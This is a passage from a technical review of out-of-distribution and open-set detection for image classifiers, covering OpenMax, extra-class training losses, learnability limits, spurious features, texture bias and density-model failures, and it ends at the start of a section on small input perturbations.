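The system combines a recurrent neural network with two classifiers built from decision trees, so the deep network may not be the only cause of the failure. The unknown recordings included both background traffic and network variants missing from the training data, and the reported figure doesn't separate them.

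Thresholds did better in a related task. *IriSig-Spoof* (2026) tested whether a system that identifies satellites by their signals could reject real spoofed signals, sent by a transmitter from 25 and 50 metres away. A score based on the highest softmax output and its lead over the second-highest ranked second among the detection scores and identified legitimate satellites most reliably. The spoofed signals evidently tended to produce unclear answers, but the classifier's training did not require this.

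### Open-space risk

A threshold also leaves a geometric problem. In *Toward Open Set Recognition* (2013), Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues proposed that a classifier should limit how much of the space far from its training data it assigns to known classes. They called the danger of labelling inputs in that region open-space risk. Mahdavi and Carvalho (2021), in *A Survey on Open Set Recognition*, give the formula for a class k as

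R_O(f) = ∫_O f_k(x) dx / ∫_S f_k(x) dx.

Here f_k(x) is 1 where the classifier assigns label k and 0 elsewhere. O is the open space, far from the training examples of class k, and S contains both O and the region around those examples. The ratio is the share of the region labelled k that lies far from those examples.

Suppose the training pictures of dogs fill a disc of radius 1 on a plane. If the classifier labels a disc of radius 2 around the same centre "dog", three quarters of the labelled area lies outside the data, so the open-space risk is 0.75. With a radius of 10, it is 0.99. A linear classifier divides the plane in two and gives "dog" an unlimited area, so almost all of that area is open space.

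Scheirer and colleagues' method minimises R_O + λR_ε, where R_O is the open space risk, R_ε is the error on the training data, and λ sets the balance between them. Without R_ε, the classifier could eliminate the open space risk by rejecting every input.

Mahdavi and Carvalho explain why Chow's rule doesn't solve this problem. For a linear classifier, a confidence threshold rejects only inputs in a strip along the boundary, where the two classes are about equally likely. The labelled area beyond that strip is still unlimited, and confidence rises with distance from the boundary, much as the ReLU theorem describes for deep networks. Scheirer and colleagues added a second, parallel boundary, which confines a class to the band between the two. The labelled region is then smaller but still infinite, because the band has no ends.

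The definition of open-space risk leaves open how to measure distance and in which space. It also measures the volume of a region rather than how often inputs occur in it. A classifier could have low open-space risk and still accept most of the unknown inputs it receives if they lie close to the training data, as foxes do to dogs.

### OpenMax: adding an unknown class after training

Bendale and Boult (2015), in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, applied this idea to networks that had already been trained. Their method, OpenMax, replaces softmax and measures distances between lists of logits. It has five steps:

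1. For each class, average the logits of the training images that the network labels correctly. The average captures the usual pattern for that class. For example, a hammerhead shark also raises the logits for other sharks and large fish, but not for baseballs.
2. Measure the distance from each of those images to its class average, and fit a Weibull distribution, a standard model for extreme values, to the largest distances. Bendale and Boult used the largest 20. The fitted cumulative probability F(d) rises from 0 to 1 as the distance d grows.
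3. For a new image, rank the classes by their logits and give each of the top α classes a weight. The class ranked i gets ω_i = 1 − ((α − i)/α) F_i(d_i), where d_i is the image's distance from that class's average. All other classes have a weight of 1.
4. Multiply each logit v_i by its weight, and give the amount removed to a new unknown class, whose logit is v_0 = Σ v_i(1 − ω_i).
5. Apply softmax to the old and new logits together. Reject the image if the unknown class wins or if the highest probability is below a threshold.

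The paper's pseudocode prints the complement of F in the third step, but its text describes F itself.

Suppose that a ten-class network gives "dog" a logit of 10 and every other class 0, with α = 10. Softmax gives "dog" 99.96%, however far the image is from the dog average. If the image is far from that average, with F = 0.9, the weight for "dog" is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.19. Its logit falls to 1.9 and the unknown class gets 8.1, so OpenMax gives "unknown" a probability of 99.5% and rejects the image. If the image is close to the average, with F = 0.1, the logits are 9.1 and 0.9, and "dog" keeps 99.9%.

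Bendale and Boult tested OpenMax on AlexNet, using 50,000 ImageNet images from known classes and 30,000 images that the network should reject. Half of the 30,000 came from 360 classes missing from the training set, and the other half were fooling images from Nguyen and colleagues' experiments. OpenMax handled 3,450 more of the 80,000 images correctly than softmax with the best threshold, a gain of 4.3 percentage points. Its gain over the unmodified network was 12.3 points.

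These figures probably overstate the gain on ordinary unknown images, because OpenMax did particularly well on the fooling images. A search that raises the logit for "baseball" doesn't usually reproduce the whole pattern of logits that a real baseball gives. A photograph of an unfamiliar shark is harder to reject, since its pattern can be nearly the same as a known shark's. Bendale and Boult therefore kept the last step's threshold, which catches some unknown images whose pattern is normal but whose logits are all low.

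OpenMax also rejects some known images. One photograph labelled as an agama, a kind of lizard, also contained a jeep. OpenMax rejected the whole photograph but accepted separate crops of the lizard and the jeep. Fitting the Weibull distribution to more than 20 distances made OpenMax reject more unknown images, but also more known ones.

Bendale and Boult prove that OpenMax limits open-space risk. But they measure distance between logits, and very different images can have similar logits. OpenMax also leaves the network unchanged, so it does not fix the problem of overlapping features.

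### Adding an extra output during training

An older approach gives the network another output from the start. Dhamija and colleagues trace it to a 1990 paper on handwritten characters by Matan and others, who added a constant α to softmax:

p(class k) = exp(z_k) / (exp(α) + Σ exp(z_j)).

The constant α acts as the logit of a "none of these" class. In the previous section, softmax gave the same 99.95% confidence for the logits 10, 2 and 1 as for 2, −6 and −7. With α = 5, the confidence is 99.3% for the first set but only 4.7% for the second. Raising the correct logit well above α also lowers the training loss, so the level of the logits becomes informative.

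In *Drainage*, Taha, Montavon and Körber (2025) combined a fixed extra logit of this kind with a new loss function that favours the extra output over a wrong class. They trained small networks on six of the ten classes in each image collection and used the other four as unknowns. The average AUROC was 0.72 on CIFAR-10 and 0.92 on house numbers, compared with 0.67 and 0.91 for MSP on an ordinarily trained network.

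Most of the improvement seems to come from the training. When Taha and colleagues ignored the extra output and used the highest probability among the known classes instead, the new network still reached 0.72 and 0.92.

A background class is an extra output trained on examples from outside the known classes. Object detectors commonly use one to mark regions of a picture that contain nothing of interest. Dhamija and colleagues point out that ordinary benchmarks make this approach look more reliable than it is, because the backgrounds in the test pictures are similar to those in training.

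They also object that a background class forces the network to put everything unknown, from letters to lorries, in one region of its feature space. Their alternative keeps only the known classes and trains the network to be unsure about the background examples. The entropic open-set loss is the usual −log p(correct class) for a known example, and for a background example it is

−(1/C) Σ log p(class k),

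where C is the number of known classes. This is smallest when all the probabilities are equal. With two classes, an output of 99% and 1% has a loss of 2.31, while an even split has a loss of 0.69.

The objectosphere loss adds a penalty on the length of the feature vector, |h|. For a known example, the penalty is λ · max(ξ − |h|, 0)², which pushes |h| above a minimum ξ. For a background example, it is λ|h|², which pushes |h| towards zero. Networks already tend to produce shorter feature vectors for unknown inputs, and the penalty strengthens this tendency. In an ordinarily trained digit network, the average feature length was 95 for known inputs and 32 for unknown ones. With the objectosphere loss, the averages were 77 and 2.

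The table shows the share of known images that each network accepted and labelled correctly when its threshold let through 1% of the unknown images. The digit network trained with letters as background examples. The CIFAR-10 network trained with half of CIFAR-100's broader categories, and its first test used classes from the other half.

| Known classes | Unknown test images | Softmax | Background class | Entropic loss | Objectosphere loss |
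|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Devanagari characters | 8% | 75% | 96% | 97% |
| Digits | Printed letters | 50% | 91% | 95% | 96% |
| Digits | CIFAR-10 photographs | 93% | 97% | 98% | 98% |
| CIFAR-10 | Unseen CIFAR-100 classes | 23% | 34% | 35% | 36% |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 46% | 48% | 43% | 51% |

Training on background examples helped the digit network greatly but helped much less with photographs. The entropic loss did worse than plain softmax on house numbers. Multiplying the softmax output by the feature length raised the objectosphere results to 43% on the unseen CIFAR-100 classes and 55% on house numbers, but the system would still reject or mislabel about half of the known images at that threshold.

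### Which unknowns does an extra class catch?

The results depend heavily on the choice of background examples. When Dhamija and colleagues used letters as background, their digit network also learned to reject photographs, but when they used photographs, it did not learn to reject letters. Their explanation is that letters resemble digits, so rejecting them requires a tight boundary around the digits, while photographs are so different that a loose boundary is enough.

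Li and colleagues tested the same weakness by training a network with three outputs, for keyboards, porcupines and everything else. They filled the third class with pictures of cups and skyscrapers. When tested on the remaining classes of CIFAR-100, the network correctly put bottles and cans in the third class but often mistook hamsters and mice for known objects. Bottles and cans are closer in meaning to the cups in that class, whereas hamsters and mice are closer to porcupines.

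Two kinds of object are a very poor sample of "everything else", so the test is better evidence of how an extra class fails than of how often it would fail with a broad collection. In Dhamija and colleagues' test on unseen CIFAR-100 classes, a broader background class raised the result from 23% to 34%. Li and colleagues accept that the approach can work if the extra examples share some structure and represent the unknowns the system will meet. They doubt this is realistic for self-driving cars, which may meet a different kind of surprise each time.

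The same dependence appears outside photography. *Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors for Open-Set RF Fingerprinting* (2026) notes that the performance of systems for recognising individual radio transmitters had varied widely with which devices researchers chose as authorised and which as outliers. A good result with one set of outliers is therefore weak evidence that a system will detect other unfamiliar transmitters.

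### An extra class that wins far from the data

One design gives a guarantee that doesn't depend on the background examples, though only for inputs extremely far from the training data. Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024), in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, add a class whose logit uses the squares of the features. With h for the list of features, the logits are

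z_k = w_k · h + b_k for each known class, and

z_unknown = w · h² + b for the extra class,

where h² means that each feature is squared and all the weights in w are positive. When the features grow without limit, their squares grow faster, so the extra logit eventually exceeds all the others. Rashid and colleagues prove that no known class can then approach 100% confidence as an input is scaled up. For ReLU networks, they also prove that almost every input ends up in the extra class if its values are multiplied by a large enough number.

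The network from the previous section with one input x and logits x and −x shows how this works. Suppose that its training data lie between −1 and 1, and that we add an extra class with logit 0.1x² − 3. At x = 1, the network still gives the first class a probability of 87%. At x = 50, the first class has a logit of 50 and the extra class has a logit of 247, so the network rejects the input with near certainty. But the extra class has the largest logit only beyond about x = 12. At x = 5, already well outside the training data, the network is still 99.6% confident in the first class.

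The guarantee matters less for photographs of new classes, which usually produce weak features whose squares are small. The extra logit is then close to its constant b, and whether it is the largest logit depends on what the network has learned. Rashid and colleagues therefore also train the extra class on outside examples, so its performance on ordinary unknown images depends partly on which examples they choose.

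### Can any method detect every kind of unknown?

A better output layer can't remove this dependence altogether. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and Liu, 2024) proves that in several settings, no method trained only on known inputs can always learn to detect unknown ones. The paper extends results that Fang and others published in 2022.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, describe the problem as follows. A learner receives examples from a distribution of known inputs. At test time, a share α of the inputs comes from a second distribution that it has never seen, and it must decide which inputs those are. Its error rate is

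(1 − α) × (share of known inputs rejected) + α × (share of unknown inputs accepted).

The learner succeeds if, given enough examples, its error is as close as required to the lowest possible error with high probability. It must do this for every pair of distributions in a chosen set, without being given information about which pair applies.

Perfect detection is impossible if the same input can be either known or unknown. Garov and Chaudhuri prove that success can be impossible even when the two kinds never overlap. Suppose known inputs are spread over all the numbers from 0 to 1 except a single number, and every unknown input equals that number. A million known examples will not include it, but they will also miss almost every other number. A learner that accepts numbers in the gaps between its examples will accept the unknown input, and one that rejects them will reject nearly all known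 inputs.

They also prove that, without further assumptions, no learner can guarantee an average error below α(1 − α), where α is the share of inputs that are unknown. If 10% of inputs are unknown, this limit is 9%, compared with an error of 10% for a system that accepts everything. This disproves a conjecture by Fang and others that detection is learnable whenever a class of rules simple enough for ordinary learning contains a perfect rule.

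Some assumptions make success possible again. In the table, "eventually" means the learner succeeds, but the number of examples it needs depends on the distributions. A fixed number means one sample size, chosen in advance, is enough for all of them.

| Assumption about the inputs | Eventually? | With a fixed number of examples? |
|---|---|---|
| Known and unknown inputs don't overlap | No | No |
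| A gap of at least a known distance separates them | Yes | If the known region has limited size |
| They don't overlap, and one of the two distributions has a smooth density | Yes | If the known region has limited size |
| They don't overlap, and the known region is convex | No, in two or more dimensions | No |
| As above, and the known distribution has a density | Yes | No, even if the region has limited size |

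If a gap separates known and unknown inputs, so that no unknown input lies within a distance τ of any known one, the learner can accept everything within τ of a training example and reject the rest. It never accepts an unknown input, and it wrongly rejects fewer known ones as its examples fill the known region. But it must know τ in advance, and filling the region can take an enormous number of examples. Covering a cube with small cubes a tenth as wide takes 1,000 of them in three dimensions but 10 billion in ten.

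A convex region has no dents or holes, so a learner can safely accept any point that lies between its examples. This approach fails if nearly all known inputs lie on the region's edge. If the edge is a circle, for example, the learner accepts only the polygon whose corners are its examples. The polygon touches the circle only at those corners, so the learner would reject almost every new input on the edge. Requiring the inputs to have a probability density rules out such cases, because it spreads the probability over the interior.

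These are worst-case results, so they don't show that detection must fail on photographs. Fang and colleagues find that some of the conditions behind their impossibility theorems may not hold in practice. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that existing detectors may work because real data and benchmarks often have helpful properties, such as a gap between known and unknown inputs.

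## Which features do networks rely on, and how do these hide unknown inputs?

A detector can use a difference between known and unknown inputs only if the network's features preserve it, and training doesn't ensure that they will. The loss depends on whether the network labels its training examples correctly, so any feature that separates the known classes lowers the loss, even one that has little to do with the object.

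Ahmed and Courville (2020) give a simple example in *Detecting Semantic Anomalies*. If only one kind of animal in the data has fur, a classifier can recognise it by the texture of its fur and ignore its shape. A classifier that does this will do well on a test set of the same animals, but it will fail to notice that a furry animal with a different shape is new.

Non-semantic features reflect background, texture, colour or image statistics rather than what the object is. They can make an unknown input look familiar or a known one look strange.

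### Familiar and unfamiliar backgrounds

Suppose a network learns to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Its training set has equally many of each, and a share s of each kind appears on its usual background, water or land. If a bird's appearance doesn't otherwise depend on the background, then by Bayes' rule the best classifier adds the evidence from the two. For a picture with water in the background, the gap between the logits for "waterbird" and "landbird" is

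gap = (evidence from the bird) + log(s / (1 − s)).

If the background is land, the last term is subtracted instead. The term is zero when s is 0.5, because the background then carries no information, and 2.2 when s is 0.9. The table shows the result for s = 0.9 when a clearly visible waterbird contributes 3.

| Picture | Evidence from the bird | Evidence from the background | Output for "waterbird" |
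|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 3 | 2.2 | 99% |
| Waterbird on land | 3 | −2.2 | 69% |
| Boat on water | 0 | 2.2 | 90% |

A system with a threshold of 80% accepts the boat as a waterbird and rejects the real waterbird on land. The classifier is still making the best possible use of its training data, because relying on the background makes it more accurate as long as every picture shows one of the two kinds of bird on the usual mix of backgrounds.

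In *BackMix*, Wang, Mu and colleagues (2025) used real photographs to test how unfamiliar backgrounds affect a network. They trained the network on 12 classes from COCO, a collection that marks the outline of each object, and used six other classes as unknowns. On unaltered photographs, the network's accuracy was 80% and the AUROC of MSP was 0.67. When they cut out the known objects and pasted them onto random backgrounds, accuracy fell to 69% and the AUROC to 0.59.

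The pasting may have caused some of that drop, since only the known images had been cut up and the result can look unnatural. When Wang and colleagues erased the background from both known and unknown images, the AUROC fell only to 0.65, although accuracy still fell to 73%. They also cite earlier experiments in which classifiers did surprisingly well on images whose main object was hidden, and in which more accurate classifiers often relied less on the background.

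Ahmed and Courville argue that an object classifier should tolerate an unusual background and flag only a new kind of object. They say that wanting it to be less sure of a known object in a new setting would amount to preferring a biased model. But what counts as unusual depends on the task. A system that classifies scenes should flag a kitchen with a bed in it, while one that recognises objects should label the bed.

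### What happens as the correlation grows

Ming, Yin and Li ran the waterbird experiment with real networks in *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-distribution Detection* (2021). A spurious correlation is a link between a label and something that doesn't determine it, such as that between waterbirds and water. The researchers trained networks on sets in which 50%, 70% or 90% of the birds appeared on their usual background. The unknown inputs were either scenes of land and water without the birds, or unrelated pictures such as house numbers and other scenes. The detector used the energy score, which is computed from all the logits.

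| Birds on their usual background | Land and water scenes: FPR@95 | AUROC | Unrelated pictures: FPR@95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 0.89 | 19% | 0.93 |
| 70% | 74% | 0.81 | 37% | 0.92 |
| 90% | 74% | 0.80 | 51% | 0.87 |

Detection got worse for both kinds of unknown input. Each figure is an average of only four runs. For the land and water scenes, FPR@95 varied by about 12 points between runs, so the rise from 60% to 74% is uncertain on its own. Ming and colleagues found similar trends on two other datasets.

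The networks evidently used the background. On average, they labelled 94% of the water scenes "waterbird" and 81% of the land scenes "landbird". But the detector still accepted 60% of the scenes when the background carried no information about the label, so the correlation between background and label can't be the only reason these scenes are hard to detect.

In another test, the networks learned to tell grey hair from other hair in portraits. About 83% of the grey-haired people were men, and about 83% of the others were women. The unknown inputs were bald men, who have no hair colour to classify. The detector accepted 71% of them, compared with 6% to 19% of unrelated pictures, and the networks labelled 87% of the bald men "grey hair". Bald men resemble the people in the training portraits in many ways besides sex, though, so this comparison probably overstates the effect of the correlation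 between sex and hair colour.

Some detectors use the network's features instead of its outputs. The Mahalanobis score, for example, measures how far an input's features lie from the average features of the nearest known class. With 70% of the birds on their usual background, it accepted only 0.8% of the unrelated pictures, while MSP accepted 48%. It accepted 69% of the land and water scenes, and MSP accepted 75%. The features contained enough information to detect house numbers almost perfectly, but much less information for distinguishing an empty lake from a lake with a bird on it.

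### Do networks recognise texture or shape?

In principle, an object is easy to separate from its background, but it is harder to tell which of the object's properties a network uses. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) compared people with four convolutional neural networks (CNNs), then the standard design for image classifiers. The researchers used software that repaints one picture in the style of another to make 1,280 images with conflicting cues, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. People and networks then assigned each image to one of 16 categories.

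Among the answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 96% of the time, AlexNet 43%, GoogLeNet 31%, ResNet-50 22% and VGG-16 17%. ResNet-50 labelled the cat "Indian elephant" with 64% confidence.

One likely reason is that local detail is enough to do well on ImageNet. Geirhos and colleagues tested networks that add up evidence from small patches but can't use the patches' arrangement. With patches of 9 by 9 pixels, such a network had the right class among its top five predictions for 70% of ImageNet pictures, compared with 93% for an ordinary ResNet-50. They then repainted every training picture in the style of a random painting, so that texture no longer indicated the class. On the repainted pictures, the patch network reached 10% and ResNet-50 reached 79%.

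After training on the repainted pictures, ResNet-50 chose the shape in 81% of the conflicting images, up from 22%. The preference for texture therefore comes largely from the training data and isn't fixed by the architecture.

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, dispute the experiment's main conclusion. They point out that the "texture" in the mixed images also included colours and pieces of outline. This texture covered the background as well as the object, so the images gave the networks more texture than shape. People answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have steered them towards shape.

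Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) raise other objections in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*. Many of the mixed images are hard to recognise. When CNNs could choose among all their classes, they identified the shape in only 4% of the images and the texture in 21%. The usual score does not show how low these figures are, because it is a ratio. A network that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same score as one that recognises 80% and 20%.

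Burgert and colleagues instead removed one kind of information at a time from ordinary photographs. They cut each picture into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the squares to disrupt the overall shape. A 6 by 6 grid also broke up local shapes, such as an ear or a wheel. They reduced texture with a smoothing filter and removed colour by converting the pictures to grey. The table shows how much of their original accuracy people and networks kept.

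| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| CLIP (trained on images and text) | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs rely mainly on local shape, and that better training reduces this reliance. But the smoothing used to remove texture and the shuffling used to remove shape were not equally strong. By the paper's measures, a smoothing filter with nearly the same settings as the one tested left about 52% of the texture, while the 6-by-6 shuffle left only about 18% of the shape. Accuracy may have fallen more after shuffling simply because shuffling destroys more information.

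Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to correct for this. They described each image with a fixed set of hand-designed features and computed J, the spread between the classes divided by the spread within them. The damage that an alteration does is then

damage = 1 − J(altered images) / J(original images).

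The damage score is 0 if the classes remain as easy to separate as before and 1 if all separation disappears. At similar levels of damage, all five CNNs tested lost more accuracy from blurring, which reduces texture, than from bending the image, which distorts shape. This supports the original claim that CNNs rely more on texture than on shape.

However, Jiang and colleagues also used different alterations, replacing the shuffled squares with smooth distortion and using a blur that weakens edges as well as texture. Even before the alterations were matched for damage, four of the five CNNs lost more accuracy from blurring than from distortion at one pair of settings. The choice of alterations may therefore explain part of the disagreement with Burgert and colleagues. The damage measure also depends on which hand-designed features it includes.

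The dispute is partly about two different questions. Mixed images show which cue a network follows when two cues conflict, while removing a cue shows how much the network relies on it in ordinary photographs. On both tests, CNNs with basic training depend more than people do on local detail, whether it is called texture or local shape. Which of the two matters more is still unsettled. The answer also varies by field. When Burgert and colleagues trained the same architecture on other kinds of images, networks for aerial photographs depended more on texture, and those for medical images more on colour.

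A network can therefore probably mistake an unfamiliar object for a known one if both have the same fur, feathers or wheels, even when their overall shapes differ. None of these three disputed experiments included unknown classes, so they don't show how often this happens.

### Do detectors notice novelty or missing familiarity?

Dietterich and Guyer (2022) studied a detection score that uses the largest logit, without softmax. In *The Familiarity Hypothesis*, they propose that this score works mainly because unknown objects lack familiar features, not because the network detects anything new in them. A network trained on cats and dogs may have features for whiskers and snouts but none for wings, so it can give an aeroplane a low score only because the whiskers and snouts are missing.

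Unknown inputs tend to produce shorter feature vectors. Dietterich and Guyer found that this happens because these inputs activate fewer features strongly. In a network trained on six CIFAR-10 classes, an image from those classes produced about ten features with a value above 1, while an image from the other four produced about six.

They also checked whether the missing features belonged to the object or the background. They trained a network on eight kinds of object, including aeroplanes and dogs, and used seven others, including cats and buses, as unknowns. In photographs of the known classes, they blurred the objects but not the backgrounds. If blurring weakened a feature, that feature must have responded at least partly to the object.

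They could then calculate why an unknown image had a low score. For the image with the lowest score, weak responses from features that normally indicate the predicted class lowered the logit by 6.2. Features that a known object would normally suppress lowered it by another 1.1, and all other features that responded to the object lowered it by less than 0.2. Across 857 unknown images, the features that normally indicate the class explained almost all of the variation in the score. In the unknown images with the highest scores, these features were more active than they usually are in known images.

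Dietterich and Guyer also tested three predictions:

| Prediction | Test | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| A score based on class-specific features beats one that uses all features | Largest logit against Mahalanobis score, CIFAR-10 | 0.88 against 0.60 |
| Hiding a known object makes it look unknown | Known objects sharp, then blurred | 0.67, then 0.54 |
| Learning more classes gives better features for detection | Ten classes of CIFAR-100, then the same ten plus 80 others | 0.76, then 0.89 |

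All three predictions came true, but they are weaker evidence than the blurring analysis because other explanations would also fit the same results. For instance, the network with 80 extra classes also had far more training images, which might improve its features for many reasons.

The Mahalanobis score did well in the waterbird experiment but poorly in Dietterich and Guyer's, probably because the unknowns were different. House numbers differ from bird photographs in their overall statistics, which affect many features at once. Dietterich and Guyer took most of their unknowns from the same collections as the known classes, so these unknowns differed from the known images mainly in what they showed.

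The hypothesis implies that a detector can miss an unfamiliar machine in a picture that also contains a dog, because the dog activates the familiar features and keeps the score high. Dietterich and Guyer suggest finding the separate objects first and scoring each one. A familiar background could have a similar effect, since an empty lake lacks the features of a bird but still has those of water.

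### The Invisible Gorilla effect

If an unfamiliar mark appears on a known object, the familiar features may all still be present, so whether a detector catches the mark depends on how the mark changes those features. Most detectors that Anthony and colleagues tested did better on marks that resembled the region the network had learned to use. The researchers named this effect after an experiment in which people counted passes between basketball players in white shirts, and many overlooked someone in a black gorilla suit who walked past the players.

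The study tested 40 detection methods with 3,795 combinations of settings on seven benchmarks. The main tests used networks that classify photographs of skin lesions as malignant or benign. Anthony and colleagues trained these networks on about 25,000 photographs without ink, rulers or colour charts, then tested whether detectors flagged photographs with ink or a chart. To compare colours, they labelled the marks in 11,355 images from three public datasets.

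The lesions were reddish brown on average. With the Mahalanobis score, the AUROC was 31.5% higher for red ink than for black ink. Only 22 photographs had red ink alone, compared with 839 for black, so this figure is less certain than the size of the study suggests. The colour charts provided many more examples, and the pattern was the same for most methods. The table shows the average loss in AUROC when the ink or chart was unlike the lesions in colour.

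| Type of detector | Methods | Average loss (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Uses features from the network's hidden layers | 17 | 7.1 |
| Uses the network's outputs or its last features | 13 | 1.5 |
| Changes how the network trains | 5 | 6.5 |
| Uses a separate model | 5 | 6.8 |

Photographs with red charts might differ from those with black ones in other ways, for example because they came from different clinics. To rule this out, Anthony and colleagues changed only the colours of the charts. They turned red, orange and yellow charts black, and gave green, blue, black and grey ones the average colour of a lesion. Nearly every method still detected the lesion-coloured charts better, usually by a few points.

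They also changed the brightness of the region that the network relies on. They trained networks to recognise enlarged hearts in chest X-rays, where the heart looks bright, and then added small squares to the test images. The Mahalanobis score detected bright squares better than dark ones, by about 6%. When they darkened the hearts in the training images and trained new networks, the score detected dark squares better, by about 4%. This is good evidence that the training images determine which marks a detector detects well. It doesn't fully isolate the role of the heart, because darkening it also changed the overall brightness of the images.

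Most of these tests use known inputs that have undergone covariate shift. The exceptions are two tests on photographs of metal nuts and pills, where ink was a new kind of defect. They had only 16 and 18 unknown images, but the losses were large. One method compares an input's features with those of the most similar training images. On the nuts, its AUROC was 0.71 for ink in the more similar colour and 0.37 for ink in the less similar colour. An AUROC below 0.5 means the method tended to rate the inked nuts as more familiar than ordinary ones.

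The proposed cause lies in how detectors weigh changes in the features. If the features vary independently, the squared Mahalanobis distance from an input to class k is

D² = Σ (h_j − μ_kj)² / σ_j²,

where h_j is the input's value for feature j, μ_kj is the class average and σ_j is the feature's standard deviation within the known classes. A large change therefore counts for little if the feature already varies widely among known inputs. Suppose that black ink changes one feature by 3, and that this feature has a standard deviation of 3. This adds only 1 to D². If red ink changes another feature by 1, but that feature has a standard deviation of 0.25, it adds 16.

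To test this explanation, Anthony and colleagues looked for the directions in feature space that best separated marks of similar and dissimilar colours. These tended to be the directions in which the training images varied most, with a rank correlation of 0.47. When they removed five of these directions from the features, the gap between colours shrank for several methods.

The explanation is plausible for the Mahalanobis score and similar methods, but it is incomplete. Some detectors that use a separate model instead of the classifier's features also did worse on dissimilar colours, so the features the classifier has learned can't be the reason in those cases.

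The size of the effect also depends on which layer supplies the features. With some layers, the Mahalanobis score detected red ink no better than purple or black. For each type of mark, Anthony and colleagues reported the setting that worked best on it, but nobody can choose a setting this way for a mark that hasn't appeared yet. Missed marks can matter, since the classifier's accuracy was 20 points lower on photographs with purple ink and 9 points lower on those with black ink.

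### Why models of image density fail too

A classifier learns only to separate the known classes, so modelling the images themselves might avoid its shortcuts. A density model learns, without labels, how probable different inputs are among the training data. The best rejection rule uses this density along with other quantities, and a standard classifier doesn't estimate it. The system could reject any input with a low density.

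In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) found that this can fail badly. They trained a density model called Glow on one collection of images and tested it on another. The table gives the results in bits per dimension, which is the negative logarithm (base 2) of the density divided by the number of pixel values. Lower figures mean the model assigns the images a higher density.

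| Training data | Known test images | Unknown test images |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.46 | House numbers: 2.39 |
| Clothing | 2.96 | Handwritten digits: 1.83 |

The model assigned higher likelihoods to the unknown images than to the known ones in both cases. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so a difference of 1.07 bits per value adds up to about 3,300 bits, which means the model gave a typical house number a density about 2³³⁰⁰ times that of a typical image like those it had trained on. Two other kinds of density model had the same problem, and averaging five copies of Glow didn't help. An image of a single colour received the highest likelihood of all, at 0.59 bits per pixel value.

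A simplified model shows how unknown images can receive a higher density than known ones. Suppose it describes each pixel value with a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, which fits the known images exactly. The unknown images have the same mean but less contrast, with a standard deviation of 0.5. Apart from a constant, the log density of a value x is −x²/2, which averages −0.5 for known images and −0.125 for unknown ones. The log density of unknown images is therefore higher by an average of 0.375 per value, which adds up to 1,152 over 3,072 values.

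The density is highest at the centre of the bell curve, where every pixel has its average value. But almost no known image lies there, because real images contain contrast. So an input can have a high density without being typical of the training data.

Nalisnick and colleagues derived a more general version of this argument. If known and unknown images have about the same average, the difference in their expected log density is approximately

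½ Tr[H(Σ_unknown − Σ_known)],

where H contains the second derivatives of the log density at the average image, Σ describes how the pixel values vary, and Tr adds up the diagonal entries of the resulting matrix. For a simplified version of Glow, H is negative, so images that vary less get a higher density. House numbers do vary less than CIFAR-10 images in all three colour channels. As the formula predicts, reducing the contrast of images made the model rate them as more likely. The formula is only an approximation, and its prediction for house numbers applies to that simplified model, but the failure itself was more widespread.

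Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, attribute such failures to the background. They treat an input as a combination of background x_B and meaningful content x_S. If the two are independent, then

log p(x) = log p(x_B) + log p(x_S).

When most of an input is background, the first term can dominate the sum. An unknown object on a common background may then have a higher density than a known object on a rare one, much like the boat and the waterbird on land.

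Ren and colleagues found a similar problem with DNA data. A system that identifies bacteria from their DNA needs to recognise when a sequence comes from a species it hasn't seen. The researchers trained a density model on sequences from known classes of bacteria and tested it on newer ones, where the AUROC was only 0.63. The density depended heavily on the share of G and C in a sequence, a basic statistic that only weakly indicates a bacterium's class.

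Ren and colleagues proposed training a second model on sequences or images with some of the letters or pixel values randomly changed. The changes destroy the meaningful patterns but leave the overall statistics mostly intact, so this model learns mainly the background. The detection score is the difference between the two log densities, log p(x) − log p₀(x), where p₀ is the second model, so the background terms largely cancel. This score detected unknown images much better than the density alone, but it relies on both models describing the background equally well. It also requires choosing how many values to change, which they did using other unknown examples or simulated ones.

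## Why do small changes to an input mislead both the classifier and the detector?

A network's output can change because of something a person can easily see, such as an ink mark or an unusual background. It can also change when the difference is nearly invisible, such as a shift of one pixel or a slight change in brightness.

Small changes to an input can cause three kinds of error in a cat-and-dog network with a reject option. The network can label a photograph of a dog as a cat. It can label the dog correctly, but with so little confidence that the detector rejects the photograph. It can also label an aeroplane as a dog with enough confidence that the detector accepts a photograph it would otherwise have rejected. Most experiments measure only one of these errors, and a low rate of one doesn't guarantee a low rate of the others.

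### How many tiny changes add up

An image of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour channels has 150,528 values. A change too small to notice in any one of them can have a large effect in total. A simple example is a linear score, which multiplies each value by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose that this score is the gap between the logits for "dog" and "cat", that its weights have an average size of 0.01, and that pixel values run from 0 to 1 in steps of 1/255. If every value moves by one step in the direction that raises the score, the score rises by

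150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255 ≈ 5.9.

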